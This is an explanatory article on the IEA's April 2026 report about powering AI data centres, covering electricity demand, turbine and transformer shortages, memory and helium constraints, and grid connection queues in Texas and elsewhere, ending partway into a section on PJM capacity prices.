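# Power bottlenecks and supply options for data centres in the IEA's April 2026 report on energy and AI

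## The report and the terms needed to read it

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers. Many data centres store files and run websites, and a growing number train and run artificial intelligence (AI). On 16 April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) published *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by Thomas Spencer, Siddharth Singh and colleagues. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* covers how much electricity data centres use, what is slowing its supply and how developers are responding. The IEA estimates that the largest AI data centres now being built in the United States will each use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households.

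The IEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that industrial countries founded in 1974, after the first oil shock, to guard against interruptions in oil supply. It now has 32 members and covers all major fuels and electricity. It published its first projections of data centre electricity use in 2017. In April 2025 it published *Energy and AI*, a global study of how much energy AI needs, how the energy sector can supply it and what AI can do for that sector. The April 2026 report, which the IEA describes as the follow-up, addresses eleven narrower questions, five of them about powering data centres.

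The IEA's data file for the report and the web page of Quentin Paletta, a co-author, both carry the date 16 April. Some outlets give a later date because they covered the report afterwards. Jonathan Spencer Jones's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), for example, appeared on the trade site Enlit on 17 April.

### Electricity use in 2025

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Total electricity demand worldwide grew 3%, according to its launch statement, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which have many servers with specialised AI chips, rose 50%.

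Terawatt-hours measure energy over a period, while gigawatts (GW) measure power at one moment, so engineers use gigawatts for the size of a power plant, a grid connection or a data centre. One GW running for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. The year's total of 485 TWh therefore equals a steady draw of about 55 GW.

AI-focused sites probably account for most of the growth. The IEA expects them to use about 465 TWh in 2030, a little over three times their 2025 level, which puts that level at roughly 150 TWh. Growth of 50% to get there means about 50 TWh of new demand in one year, out of about 70 TWh for data centres of every kind. (For the whole sector the IEA projects about 950 TWh in 2030; Euronews, in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), reported a newer IEA figure of roughly 1,000 TWh in November.)

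Data centres still account for only slightly more than 1.5% of global electricity demand. But they cluster, and their share can reach 20% to 30% in the states and metropolitan areas where they do. A power shortage can therefore be severe in northern Virginia but barely visible in global statistics.

The IEA estimated the 485 TWh using a model that starts from server shipments, because nobody has metered the whole sector. Company disclosures cover only part of the total and arrive late. The four largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet), used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimates for all data centres that year. The IEA had to derive Amazon's figure from its water use, and none of the four had reported for 2025 when the IEA wrote. The IEA says growth in 2025 was in line with its earlier projections, but this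 gives the estimate limited support because both rely on the same kind of shipment data.

### The gap in building times

The report's main claim about power is that a developer can build a data centre in one to two years, while major transmission lines and power plants that can run on demand take much longer. The IEA concludes that electricity has become a "binding constraint" in some areas, meaning that more money or more customers would not get the data centre open any sooner. The lead times it gives for power infrastructure range from two or three years for a transformer to as many as ten for a grid connection.

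Two details in the report soften the contrast. Memory for AI chips is in short supply, and a new memory factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so a finished building may wait for computers as well as for power. Operators also install servers in stages, so a site rarely needs its full supply on the day it opens. The grid operator still has to reserve that full supply, which creates problems for everyone else on the network. Data centres wait and local prices may rise if utilities build too slowly, but somebody has to pay for idle equipment if they build for demand that never arrives.

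### The path from power plant to server

Electricity for a grid-connected data centre comes from power plants, some of them hundreds of kilometres away. High-voltage transmission lines carry it to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage before the power enters the site. It then passes through uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units, usually batteries, which take over the moment the grid fails and carry the load until backup generators start. Operators typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Many grids do not meet that target on their own.

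The last stretch runs from the UPS to the chips. Equipment along the way converts the grid's alternating current to the direct current that chips use and lowers the voltage, losing some energy as heat at each step. AI has made this stretch much harder to design. A rack (a cabinet of servers) with NVIDIA's 2020 generation of AI chips needed about 13 kilowatts. A rack with its Blackwell generation needs 130, and NVIDIA has announced racks that need 600. With conventional wiring, the power equipment for such racks would take up as much room as the computers. Designers are therefore moving from 400 volts of alternating current towards 800 volts of direct current. Doubling the voltage lets a copper cable a quarter of the size carry the same power, and direct current removes some of the conversion steps.

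The table places the constraints that the IEA describes along this path, with the main responses to each.

| Point on the path | Constraint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Too few gas turbines for the orders | Contracts with reactors, renewables and geothermal plants; more turbine production |
| Transmission lines | Slow permits and construction | Sites beside existing power plants; flexible demand |
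| Grid connection | Long queues for studies and upgrades | Onsite gas plants; non-firm connections |
| Substation | Long lead times for transformers | More transformer production |
| Backup and conversion | Rapid swings in the power that AI chips draw | Batteries and capacitors at the site |
| Servers | Shortage of AI memory and other chip capacity | New chip factories |

A lead time is the wait between ordering equipment and receiving it. A connection queue is a grid operator's list of projects waiting to be connected. While they wait, the operator studies whether the network can carry each new load safely and what upgrades that would require.

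Onsite generation means power plants at the data centre that supply it directly. It lets a developer avoid the transmission lines and the connection queue, but it doesn't ease the shortage of turbines, and a gas plant also needs a pipeline. A non-firm connection keeps the data centre on the grid but allows the operator to cut its supply at agreed times. In exchange, the developer may get connected sooner, because the network doesn't have to carry the full load when it is most strained.

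Under a power purchase agreement (PPA), a company agrees to buy electricity from a generator for years ahead, which helps the generator's owner finance the plant. The plant may be far from the data centre, so a company can contract for wind power while its servers run on whatever mix the local grid supplies. Small modular reactors (SMRs) are reactors of up to about 300 megawatts (MW) that their designers intend to make largely in factories. Many agreements to buy power from SMRs are conditional offtake agreements, which are less binding than PPAs because the buyer must take the output only if certain conditions are met first, such as the developer financing and building the plant.

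### Nameplate, peak and average

A "1 GW data centre" usually means one with a nameplate capacity of 1 GW, which is the most power its design allows it to draw. Actual use is lower, and two ratios describe it. The load factor is average draw divided by peak draw, and capacity utilisation is average draw divided by nameplate capacity.

A data centre with a nameplate capacity of 100 MW might draw 51 MW on average over a year and never more than 60 MW. Its load factor would be 51/60, or 85%, and its capacity utilisation would be 51/100, or 51%. The high load factor suggests a steady customer that keeps power plants and lines busy, while the capacity utilisation shows that, on average, nearly half of the capacity it reserved went unused.

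Real sites show the same split. The IEA gives typical load factors of 75% to 90%, based on a dataset of large UK data centres. For utilisation, it cites the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation with close ties to US utilities. EPRI found that the hyperscale sites it examined used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average, against 57% for smaller co-location sites, which rent space to several tenants. Operators leave some capacity unused for reliability, and some because they fill their buildings in stages. Some unused capacity is also strategic, because operators have good reason to request more than they need yet where grid capacity is scarce.

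A high load factor spreads the fixed cost of plants and wires over more electricity, which can lower the cost of each unit. Low utilisation can raise the unit cost if the utility has built for the nameplate figure, and in a congested area it also keeps other customers from using the spare capacity. Neither ratio measures how smoothly a site draws power from second to second, because both are averages over long periods.

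Some capacity figures count only the servers. The IEA's estimate of the AI servers added each year, for instance, leaves out cooling. Engineers work out the whole site's demand by multiplying the servers' demand by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. The best large sites have a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2, while older ones run at 1.5 to 1.7. At a PUE of 1.2, a site whose servers draw 1 GW needs a supply of 1.2 GW.

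### Kinds of evidence

The findings on bottlenecks and supply rest on evidence of very different kinds:

- Trade records show the equipment that buyers have ordered, such as gas turbines, along with prices and delivery times.
- Queue records show how much power projects have requested from a grid operator, whether or not anyone goes on to build them.
- Satellite images show visible progress at a site, from cleared land to finished buildings.
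- Engineering calculations estimate how much generating capacity a site needs for a chosen level of reliability, and what its electricity would cost.
- Load measurements record the power that working data centres draw, over anything from fractions of a second to a year.
- System models estimate how much new load a grid could carry if data centres cut their use in its tightest hours, and field trials test how far a working data centre can do so.
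- Contracts show what companies have agreed to buy, on terms that may or may not bind them.
- Projections estimate future electricity use from expected server shipments and assumptions about how those servers will run.

The IEA also looks at share prices and at forward electricity prices (prices traders agree today for power in later years). Both reflect investors' and traders' expectations, so they are poor evidence of what anyone is building.

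Much of the report's data comes from outside the IEA. The figures on turbine orders come from McCoy, a firm that tracks the power equipment market, and those on server shipments from the research firm Omdia. The list of planned gas plants comes from Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit organisation that keeps databases of energy projects. The IEA's own contribution was mostly to check the listed gas plants against satellite images, calculate how much spare capacity they would need, and run the demand model.

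### Authors and reviewers

Spencer and Singh coordinated the work under Laura Cozzi, the IEA's director for sustainability, technology and outlooks. Staff who led separate analyses include Julie Dallard and Max Schoenfisch (onsite power) and Vincent Jacamon (the demand model). The report carries the usual notice that it reflects the views of the IEA's Secretariat and not necessarily those of IEA member countries.

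The IEA names 30 reviewers from most sides of the market who commented on drafts. The list includes GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, and Hitachi Energy, which makes transformers. It also includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build and run data centres, and NVIDIA, which designs the chips inside many of them. Another reviewer is PJM, which operates the grid that serves northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre cluster. The remaining reviewers include government officials and independent researchers such as Jonathan Koomey and George Kamiya.

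Reviewers like these can catch errors that an outsider would miss because they see unpublished order books and load data. Many also have a financial interest in the subject. A turbine maker gains when buyers believe turbines are scarce, and a cloud company gains when regulators believe grid connections take too long. Nothing in the report indicates that any reviewer changed a finding, and commenting on a draft does not mean approving it.

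Global Energy Monitor, EPRI and NVIDIA each had a reviewer on the list, and each also supplied data or published figures that the IEA uses. Readers who treat these organisations' figures as independent support for the IEA's may therefore count the same data twice. For example, the IEA and Global Energy Monitor totals for planned onsite gas plants come from the same database, so agreement between them adds little evidence that either is correct.

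## Orders, prices and delivery times: turbines, transformers and chips

According to the IEA, buyers in early 2026 could expect to wait two to three years for a transformer and about five years for a gas turbine. Makers of AI servers could not get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip, and the market research firm IDC thought the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

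Trade records like these are weaker evidence of why buyers placed their orders, and they rarely show whether a particular data centre opened late.

### Transformers

A transformer has a core of grain-oriented steel, which steelmakers roll and heat to align its crystals, which lets a magnetic field pass through with little loss. The IEA lists this steel as a bottleneck, along with a severe worldwide shortage of power engineers, site technicians and skilled transformer builders. A manufacturer that builds a new production hall still has to find the steel and train the staff.

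Manufacturers are expanding anyway. By the time the IEA wrote, Siemens Energy, a German maker of turbines and grid equipment, had raised its transformer capacity by 20% and had €42 billion of grid equipment on order. In August, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reported that the company plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. At GE Vernova, the American manufacturer, revenue from electrical equipment grew 25% in a year, but the order backlog grew 30%.

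Data centres are a growing part of this market, but they compete with many other buyers. In October 2025 Utility Dive reported that hyperscale data centres had ordered $900 million of GE Vernova's electrical equipment since January, compared with $600 million in all of 2024. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, also attributed the growth to general electrification and to utilities building transmission lines. The wait of two to three years given in the April report is an average across all these customers.

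### The turbine boom of 2025

The report gives more detail on orders for gas turbines than for any other equipment. Worldwide orders rose 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years and the second-highest on record. Buyers in the United States ordered roughly 54 GW, while orders from elsewhere rose by a third and made up nearly 60% of the market. Together, the leading manufacturers could build 50 to 60 GW a year.

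The IEA shows the world total only as a bar on a chart, but its other figures allow an estimate. If 54 GW was a little over 40% of the market, buyers worldwide ordered about 130 GW in one year, equal to between 2.2 and 2.6 years of factory output. The growth rates also give approximate figures for 2024. Only the 54 GW in this table comes directly from the IEA; the other numbers are derived and rounded.

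| Buyers | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 GW | 54 GW | 35 GW |
| Rest of the world | 57 GW | 76 GW | 19 GW |
| World | 76 GW | 130 GW | 54 GW |

By this calculation, American orders nearly tripled and accounted for almost two-thirds of the worldwide increase, even though most turbines went to buyers elsewhere.

### How much of the boom came from data centres

The IEA concludes that data centres were not the main driver of the worldwide surge in turbine orders. Outside the United States, they have not added much to growth in electricity demand, except in a few countries such as Ireland and Malaysia. US buyers ordered only about 10% of their turbines to power data centres directly. That is around 5 GW, or 4% of the derived world total, and far less than the onsite gas capacity developers have announced.

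The indirect effect of data centres on turbine orders is harder to measure. Another 24 GW of the American orders came from states where data centres already use a lot of power or where their power use is growing fast. Utilities there may have bought turbines because of data centres, or because of new factories and electric heating, and the order records don't show which. Orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres, which suggests a wider cause.

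If data centres were behind all 24 GW, their total including direct purchases would be about 29 GW, less than a quarter of world orders. The IEA's conclusion therefore holds for total orders, but it is less certain for the increase. If data centres had accounted for no orders in 2024, those 29 GW would equal a little over half of the 54 GW rise. That assumption is extreme, and a more realistic one would leave data centres as a large contributor to the rise but probably not the largest.

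None of these numbers capture the indirect effect of data centres on other buyers' orders. The IEA describes a "scarcity mentality" in which companies rush to lock in orders because waits are lengthening and prices are rising. If a utility in Asia orders two years early for this reason, American data centres may have helped to create the queue it is trying to avoid.

Kauf (2026), *Powering the Digital Economy*, a June presentation by an IEA analyst, repeated the explanation that demand came from general growth in electricity use, plus data centres in some regions. Later in 2026, turbine makers gave data centres a somewhat larger role. In Jaffe (2026), *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that a lot of capacity had gone to data centres and the United States, and that many other buyers had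 put off their decisions as a result. If so, data centres have been displacing other customers as well as adding to them. By autumn, data centre operators made up about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 buyers of gas equipment, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the trade site Data Center Dynamics. This is a share of customers, not gigawatts, so it doesn't contradict the IEA's 4%, but it suggests that direct purchases now matter more than they did in 2025.

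### Why turbine makers expand slowly

Orders in 2025 were the highest in at least 25 years, but manufacturers went through a long period of weak demand in between. A factory that opens in 2029 has to earn back its cost in the 2030s, when the current surge in orders may be over. The IEA finds that most large manufacturers are therefore shortening production times and increasing output at existing plants. Only small manufacturers with little existing capacity have announced more ambitious growth.

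| Maker | Plan in the IEA's April report | Position in August 2026, from Jaffe |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova (United States) | 20 GW a year by mid-2026, 24 GW by 2028 | Plan for 30 GW a year in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy (Germany) | From 17 GW in 2024 to an average of 22 GW in 2025–2027 and 30 GW by 2028–2030 | Capacity for about 30 more medium-sized turbines since 2025, with 15 more to come |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | 30% more capacity | Double the 2024 capacity |
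| Caterpillar (United States) | 250% more turbine production by 2030, after a 2022 peak of 1.2 GW | – |
| Bloom Energy (United States; fuel cells) | 2 GW by 2026 | – |
| Boom Supersonic (United States) | 2 GW by 2028 | – |

GE Vernova's August target and Mitsubishi's target are both higher than the ones the IEA lists, though Mitsubishi had announced in 2025, months before the IEA's report, that it planned to double capacity. If GE Vernova and Siemens Energy meet their targets, they alone will be able to build about 60 GW a year in 2030, as much as all the leading makers could in early 2026. That would still be less than half of what buyers ordered in 2025, but it would clear a backlog quickly if orders fell.

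Turbine makers are keeping the option to halt their expansions. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thought GE Vernova would carry out the increase to 30 GW only if future orders became firmer. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately seek twice as many orders. Deliveries can also fall short of planned capacity. Bruch expected Siemens Energy to deliver 15 to 16 GW of turbines this year, well below the 22 GW average the IEA lists for 2025 to 2027, although the two figures may not count the same products.

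### Turbine backlogs in late 2026

The queue for gas turbines has grown since April. GE Vernova (2026) reported that its backlog and reservations rose from 83 to 100 GW in the first quarter, and Martucci (2026) reported that they had reached 116 GW by the end of June. By then, the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. It signed agreements for 20 GW in the second quarter and shipped 3 GW.

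In the same three months, Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW, booked 15 GW and ended with a backlog of 69 GW. It quotes waits of about three years or more. Mitsubishi's backlog was between 32 and 35 GW (Jaffe gives both figures), up from 23 GW in 2025.

Dividing a backlog by annual output gives a rough check on the quoted waits. GE Vernova's 116 GW is almost six years of work at 20 GW a year and almost five at 24 GW, which fits deliveries in 2031. Siemens Energy's 69 GW is about three years of work at 22 GW a year, or more than four at the rate Bruch gave for this year. The three makers' combined backlog is between 217 and 220 GW, about four years of output at the industry's capacity in early 2026. The IEA's average of about five years therefore fitted GE Vernova's queue in the summer but overstated the wait for a buyer who could use a Siemens Energy turbine.

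The most recent figures cover July to September. GE Vernova had signed agreements for 52 GW since January and expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to ServerNews. In July its target had been 125 GW. It expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

Even so, the pace of signing seems to have eased. The company signed at least 17 GW in the first quarter, since its total grew by that much after deducting shipments, and 20 GW in the second. That leaves at most 15 GW for the third. The headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* is consistent with a slowdown. One slower quarter is limited evidence, though, and may mean only that the company has few early delivery dates left to sell.

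### What a lead time measures

GE Vernova's 116 GW gas turbine backlog includes both signed orders and slot reservations, by which a customer holds a place in the factory's schedule before ordering a specific machine. Customers follow through on many of these reservations, and in the second quarter they turned 10 GW of them into firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). But a developer who isn't sure which maker will deliver first has reason to reserve with two and later drop one, and until then both makers count the same power plant. Buyers who fear missing out are the most likely to do this, so double ordering probably grows with the queue and makes it look longer than it is.

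Shipments and firm orders are harder to inflate. Rising prices are also useful evidence because they show that buyers will pay more for a turbine, although duplicate orders push prices up too.

A single lead time for gas turbines may not be accurate for either heavy-duty or aeroderivative models. Heavy-duty turbines are large and bought mostly by utilities, while aeroderivative turbines are lighter, derive from aircraft engines and suit onsite plants better. In the second quarter, GE Vernova took orders for 52 heavy-duty and 61 aeroderivative turbines. Lead times also apply to customers ordering today, so a utility that reserved a turbine in 2023 may receive it well before a data centre developer that has more money but ordered later.

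For the same reason, adding a turbine's lead time to a data centre's construction time would exaggerate the delay. Developers can order equipment before they have a site, buy a smaller model that is available sooner or connect to a grid whose utility already has the equipment. With a five-year lead time, a turbine ordered today won't help before about 2031, but finding out how many data centres are waiting for one requires evidence from the sites.

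### Memory and the limit on AI servers

In 2025 the main limit on AI chip production was packaging, the last stage of manufacture, when factories enclose the finished silicon and connect it to power and cooling. By the end of the year memory had become a limit too. The leading AI chip systems of 2027 will contain more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory, up from less than 150 in 2023.

High-bandwidth memory also needs three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as conventional memory (wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips). When manufacturers switch production lines to it, they make less conventional memory, so the shortage spreads to buyers who have nothing to do with AI. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, according to the IEA, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Manufacturers are building new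 factories, but each takes about two years to bring into operation.

A shortage of memory chips limits electricity demand because a data centre without servers draws very little power. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling and other overheads at a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, those servers would need about 30 GW of supply. If utilities connected 40 GW of new AI sites in a year, about 10 GW of that capacity would go unused until more memory was available. The IEA notes that 25 GW a year is close to the growth it already assumes in its central projection.

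Power shortages matter even before 2028. Servers can go wherever there is electricity, so a shortage in Virginia may send them to Texas without reducing the number installed worldwide. That makes a large difference to the developer in Virginia and to the people who live near the site in Texas. Power would limit the world total only if the places with spare supply could not take all the servers the chip industry makes.

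The 25 GW figure is approximate because it depends on how much power a server draws per gigabyte of memory, which changes with every generation of chips. Makers could also spread the same memory over more servers by putting less in each one, though the models that run on them need more and more memory.

### Helium and Chinese supply

Chip factories use helium to cool their equipment and keep it free of contamination, and have no equally good substitute for it when making high-performance chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. Strikes then damaged its production site at Ras Laffan, the state producer declared force majeure (a legal release from its delivery contracts), and the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed shipping.

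The IEA quotes two different measures of the helium loss. Press reports in March 2026 gave a cut of about 14% in annual helium exports, which is only about 5% of world supply if the figure refers to Qatar's exports. The US Geological Survey gave a temporary loss of about a third of world production, which is everything Qatar made. The damage to AI chips would depend mostly on how long the larger loss lasted. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, had been buying more than half their helium from the Gulf. In April their factories were still running on stocks and on contracts with other suppliers, so the loss threatened chip production but had not yet been shown to reduce it.

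China's position in power equipment is also more a risk to future supply than a cause of current shortages. Its share is largest in the materials and components that the newest data centre designs need.

| Material or component | Use in a data centre | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Refined gallium | Gallium nitride semiconductors that lower the voltage for racks and chips | 99% of supply |
| Silicon carbide electronics | Converting the grid's alternating current to 800-volt direct current | About 50% of supply |
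| High-purity silicon | Raw material for silicon carbide | 95% of the market |
| Ferrite cores | Solid-state transformers, which control voltage electronically | About 60% of the market |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Absorbing swings in power use | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |

A high share does no harm while trade flows freely, and it may lower costs, as it did in silicon carbide, where price pressure from Chinese producers drove the leading American maker into bankruptcy in 2025. The danger is that governments could impose export controls, and they have already restricted trade in some of the minerals and battery parts on this list. Data centres that keep conventional 400-volt wiring are less exposed because they need less of the new electronics.

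Much of this technology is still at an early stage, including solid-state transformers. They need about 70% less material than ordinary transformers, which would help with the steel shortage, but in April the IEA found that large ones were not yet commercially available. By autumn a hyperscaler had ordered a 6 MW outdoor unit from GE Vernova, ServerNews reported. A 1 GW campus would need well over 100 units of that size.

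### Share prices of energy companies

The IEA also looked for the effect of AI in the stock market. Between December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and January 2026, the total share value of US utilities rose 17% outside the main data centre regions and about 38% inside them. Both groups gained less than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which rose more than 70%. The companies that grew faster than before included makers of gas turbines and grid equipment, fuel cell and geothermal firms, and US nuclear companies. Some of these groups gained more in percentage terms than AI companies.

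Two groups of shares can both rise over three years for unrelated reasons. The IEA therefore ran a regression on daily price movements, asking whether energy shares had come to move more closely with AI shares after ChatGPT's release than in the period from January 2018 to November 2022. A model of this type has roughly the following form:

$$r_{\text{energy}} = a + b\,r_{\text{AI}} + c\,P + d\,(P \times r_{\text{AI}}) + \text{controls}$$

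Here $r$ is the day's percentage change in price, and $P$ is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The coefficient of interest, $d$, measures how much the relationship between AI and energy shares changed after the release. For example, if $b$ were 0.3 and $d$ were 0.4, a 1% daily rise in AI shares would on average have added 0.3% to energy shares before the release and 0.7% after it. The controls remove some effects of the wider market and of US policy, including the Inflation Reduction Act and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

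The IEA found no statistically significant change in the link for most energy companies, including US utilities. The link strengthened most for makers of heavy gas turbines and grid equipment and for US nuclear companies.

These companies would be expected to gain from data centres, but the regression can't show that data centres caused the change. Investors who expect electricity use to rise generally might buy shares in both turbine makers and AI companies. Funds that trade "AI stocks" as a group may also include turbine makers, so the shares would move together regardless of what the makers sell. The IEA says it could not control for such market sentiment. The order records give another reason for doubt, since turbine makers' shares came to follow AI stocks even though their direct sales to data centres were a small part of world orders in 2025.

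The closer link could still affect how quickly the equipment shortage eases. When a company's share price falls, it finds it harder to issue stock or refinance its debts, and raising money for new factories costs more. A sharp drop in AI shares could therefore make turbine makers more cautious about expanding, even if utilities still wanted the turbines.

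## Connection queues: how long the wait is and how much of it is real

A developer that has ordered servers and transformers may still have no right to draw power from the grid. The IEA finds that the wait for a connection can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions, or one to two times the wait for a gas turbine. This range describes slow places and may not be typical, since the IEA gives no average. It also doesn't separate the time spent on studies from the time spent on construction.

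Data centres share these queues with wind farms, solar farms, batteries and other large electricity users, which all need studies from the same grid operators. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects across all these groups are stalled waiting for a connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026).

### How a large user gets connected

The details differ between countries, but the main steps are similar. Texas is a useful example because its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes how far projects have progressed.

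1. The developer asks the local utility for a connection, giving the site, the amount of power and the date it wants to start.
2. Engineers model the network with the new load added. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, including when another line or a power plant has failed. ERCOT reviews the studies and may approve only some of the megawatts.
3. The utility builds what the studies call for, which may be a substation beside the data centre or a stronger line many kilometres away. Under "shallow" charging the developer pays only for its direct link to the grid, and under "deep" charging it also pays for reinforcements further away.
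4. The operator gives approval to energise, meaning to switch on the connection, and the data centre starts adding servers.

According to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), ERCOT first ran an interim version of this process because more large users were asking for connections on short timelines. The state regulator approved permanent rules in May 2025.

Construction is part of the wait. The utility has to wait for transformers, and a new transmission line also needs permits and land. The connection studies can be slow too, because the result for one project depends on the projects ahead of it. If a 1 GW data centre drops out, it frees the lines it would have used, and engineers may have to redo the studies for everyone behind it, which can delay projects that already have customers.

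### The Texas queue

By December 2024, large users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 63 GW of connections. The total more than doubled in four months and passed 230 GW in January 2026. For comparison, the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is 85 GW.

| Date | Requests from large users | Multiple of record peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW | 0.7 |
| April 2025 | 130 GW | 1.5 |
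| November 2025 | 226 GW | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | over 230 GW | 2.7 |
| Early April 2026 | over 410 GW | 4.8 |
| Late May 2026 | 438 GW | 5.2 |

The figures for December, April and January come from the IEA. The November total is from Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025), and the May total is from New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the requests at the end of 2024. By June 2026 their share was almost 90% (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

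The jump in spring 2026 came mostly from one utility. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributed it to a large set of requests that Oncor Electric Delivery had submitted for its customers. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a private tracker built from ERCOT's slides, shows an increase of 172 GW in March alone, which is twice the state's record demand. It seems more likely that Oncor passed on requests it had been collecting than that developers planned that much new demand in a month.

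According to the same tracker, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to energise by March 2026 and had observed 3.9 GW in operation. The load in operation was less than 1% of the May total, but a low share is expected because most of the requests are recent and are for later years.

A fairer test is to look at projects that should have started by now. White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025) charts ERCOT data from June 2025, apparently as a running total of requests by the year developers wanted power. It shows about 18 GW by 2025, 37 GW by 2026 and 156 GW by 2030. The 3.9 GW operating in March 2026 is about a fifth of what developers had wanted by the end of 2025, and the 9.0 GW with approval is about half.

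Some of the missing projects are probably late and others will never exist, but the totals don't show which are which. The operating figure also understates what ERCOT has connected. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), the figure is the sum of the highest load each site has reached so far, and a site that fills its building in stages may be far below its final load.

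### Duplicate and speculative requests

A company that needs one 500 MW data centre may apply at four sites and build at whichever gets power first. Grid operators then record 2 GW of requests for 500 MW of demand. If the sites are in Texas, Ohio and Virginia, no single operator can see the duplication. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many requests in Texas as "phantom" loads from hyperscalers comparing sites.

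Speculative requests, by contrast, may come from a landowner or small developer who has no tenant but applies because a place in the queue makes a site worth more. Both kinds of request make sense for the applicant when applying is cheap and the wait is long. As with turbine reservations, a longer queue gives applicants a reason to join earlier and in more places.

A rough calculation shows that most of the Texas queue can't be built on the dates developers have requested. About 390 GW of the May total was for data centres. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At that price, 390 GW would cost $16 trillion to $20 trillion, while the IEA expects investment in data centres worldwide to total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030.

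The other calculation uses the shortage of memory chips, which limits new AI data centres worldwide to roughly 30 GW of demand a year through 2027. Filling the Texas requests at that rate would take the whole world's supply for 13 years. Yet Henry (2026), in *Large Load Update*, reported that most projects in the Texas queue aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028 and that 80 of them were larger than 1 GW. (Henry dates these figures to October 2026, but the total given with them, just over 200 GW, fits October 2025.)

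ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says its own forecasts are wrong because of the large number of data centre requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). If the forecasts were right, Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years.

However, dismissing the queue could be as serious a mistake as believing it, because even a small share of real projects would matter. If one request in ten led to a working site at full size, Texas would gain about 44 GW of demand, half its current record. The state added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, Latitude Media reported, with another 9 GW due in early 2026. Developers have withdrawn around 35% of the gas plants proposed for the state's $9 billion support fund, partly because of the turbine shortage.

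*CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026) reports that CenterPoint, which serves Houston, expects its load to grow 50% by the end of 2029, largely because of data centres. Utilities earn money by building, so CenterPoint has an interest in forecasting growth, but its forecast is far more modest than the growth implied by the statewide queue.

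### Caps and local opposition

When a grid operator can't tell which requests are real, it may cap connections, as Alberta's did. After the provincial government set out to attract data centres, developers asked for 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand. The operator temporarily capped connections at 1.2 GW, or 7.5% of what they had requested. The cap protects the grid whatever share of the requests is real, but the operator still has to decide which projects should get the 1.2 GW.

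In 2025 the IEA noted that several other jurisdictions had paused new connections while operators worked through their backlogs. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for 200 MW.

A developer with a place in the queue may also still face local opposition. In the second quarter of 2025, such opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects in the United States, with a combined planned investment of $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. Residents' concerns included the environment and electricity bills. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, $98 billion would pay for about 2 to 2.5 GW of AI data centres. The projects' actual capacity could be higher, since some announced budgets leave out the servers.

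This count combines projects that opponents stopped with projects they only slowed, so it doesn't show how much capacity the country lost. A developer refused in one county may apply in another, adding another request to the queue. The IEA also expects opposition to threaten the tax exemptions that many states offer. Losing those exemptions would affect even projects that face no protest.

### Capacity prices in PJM

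Electricity prices in PJM, the grid that covers northern Virginia, are some evidence that the requests are real and that supply is not keeping up. PJM holds auctions in which it pays generators to be available in a future year, whether or not they run, and electricity customers ultimately pay for this. At $300 per megawatt-day, for example, a plant credited with 500 MW would earn $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year.

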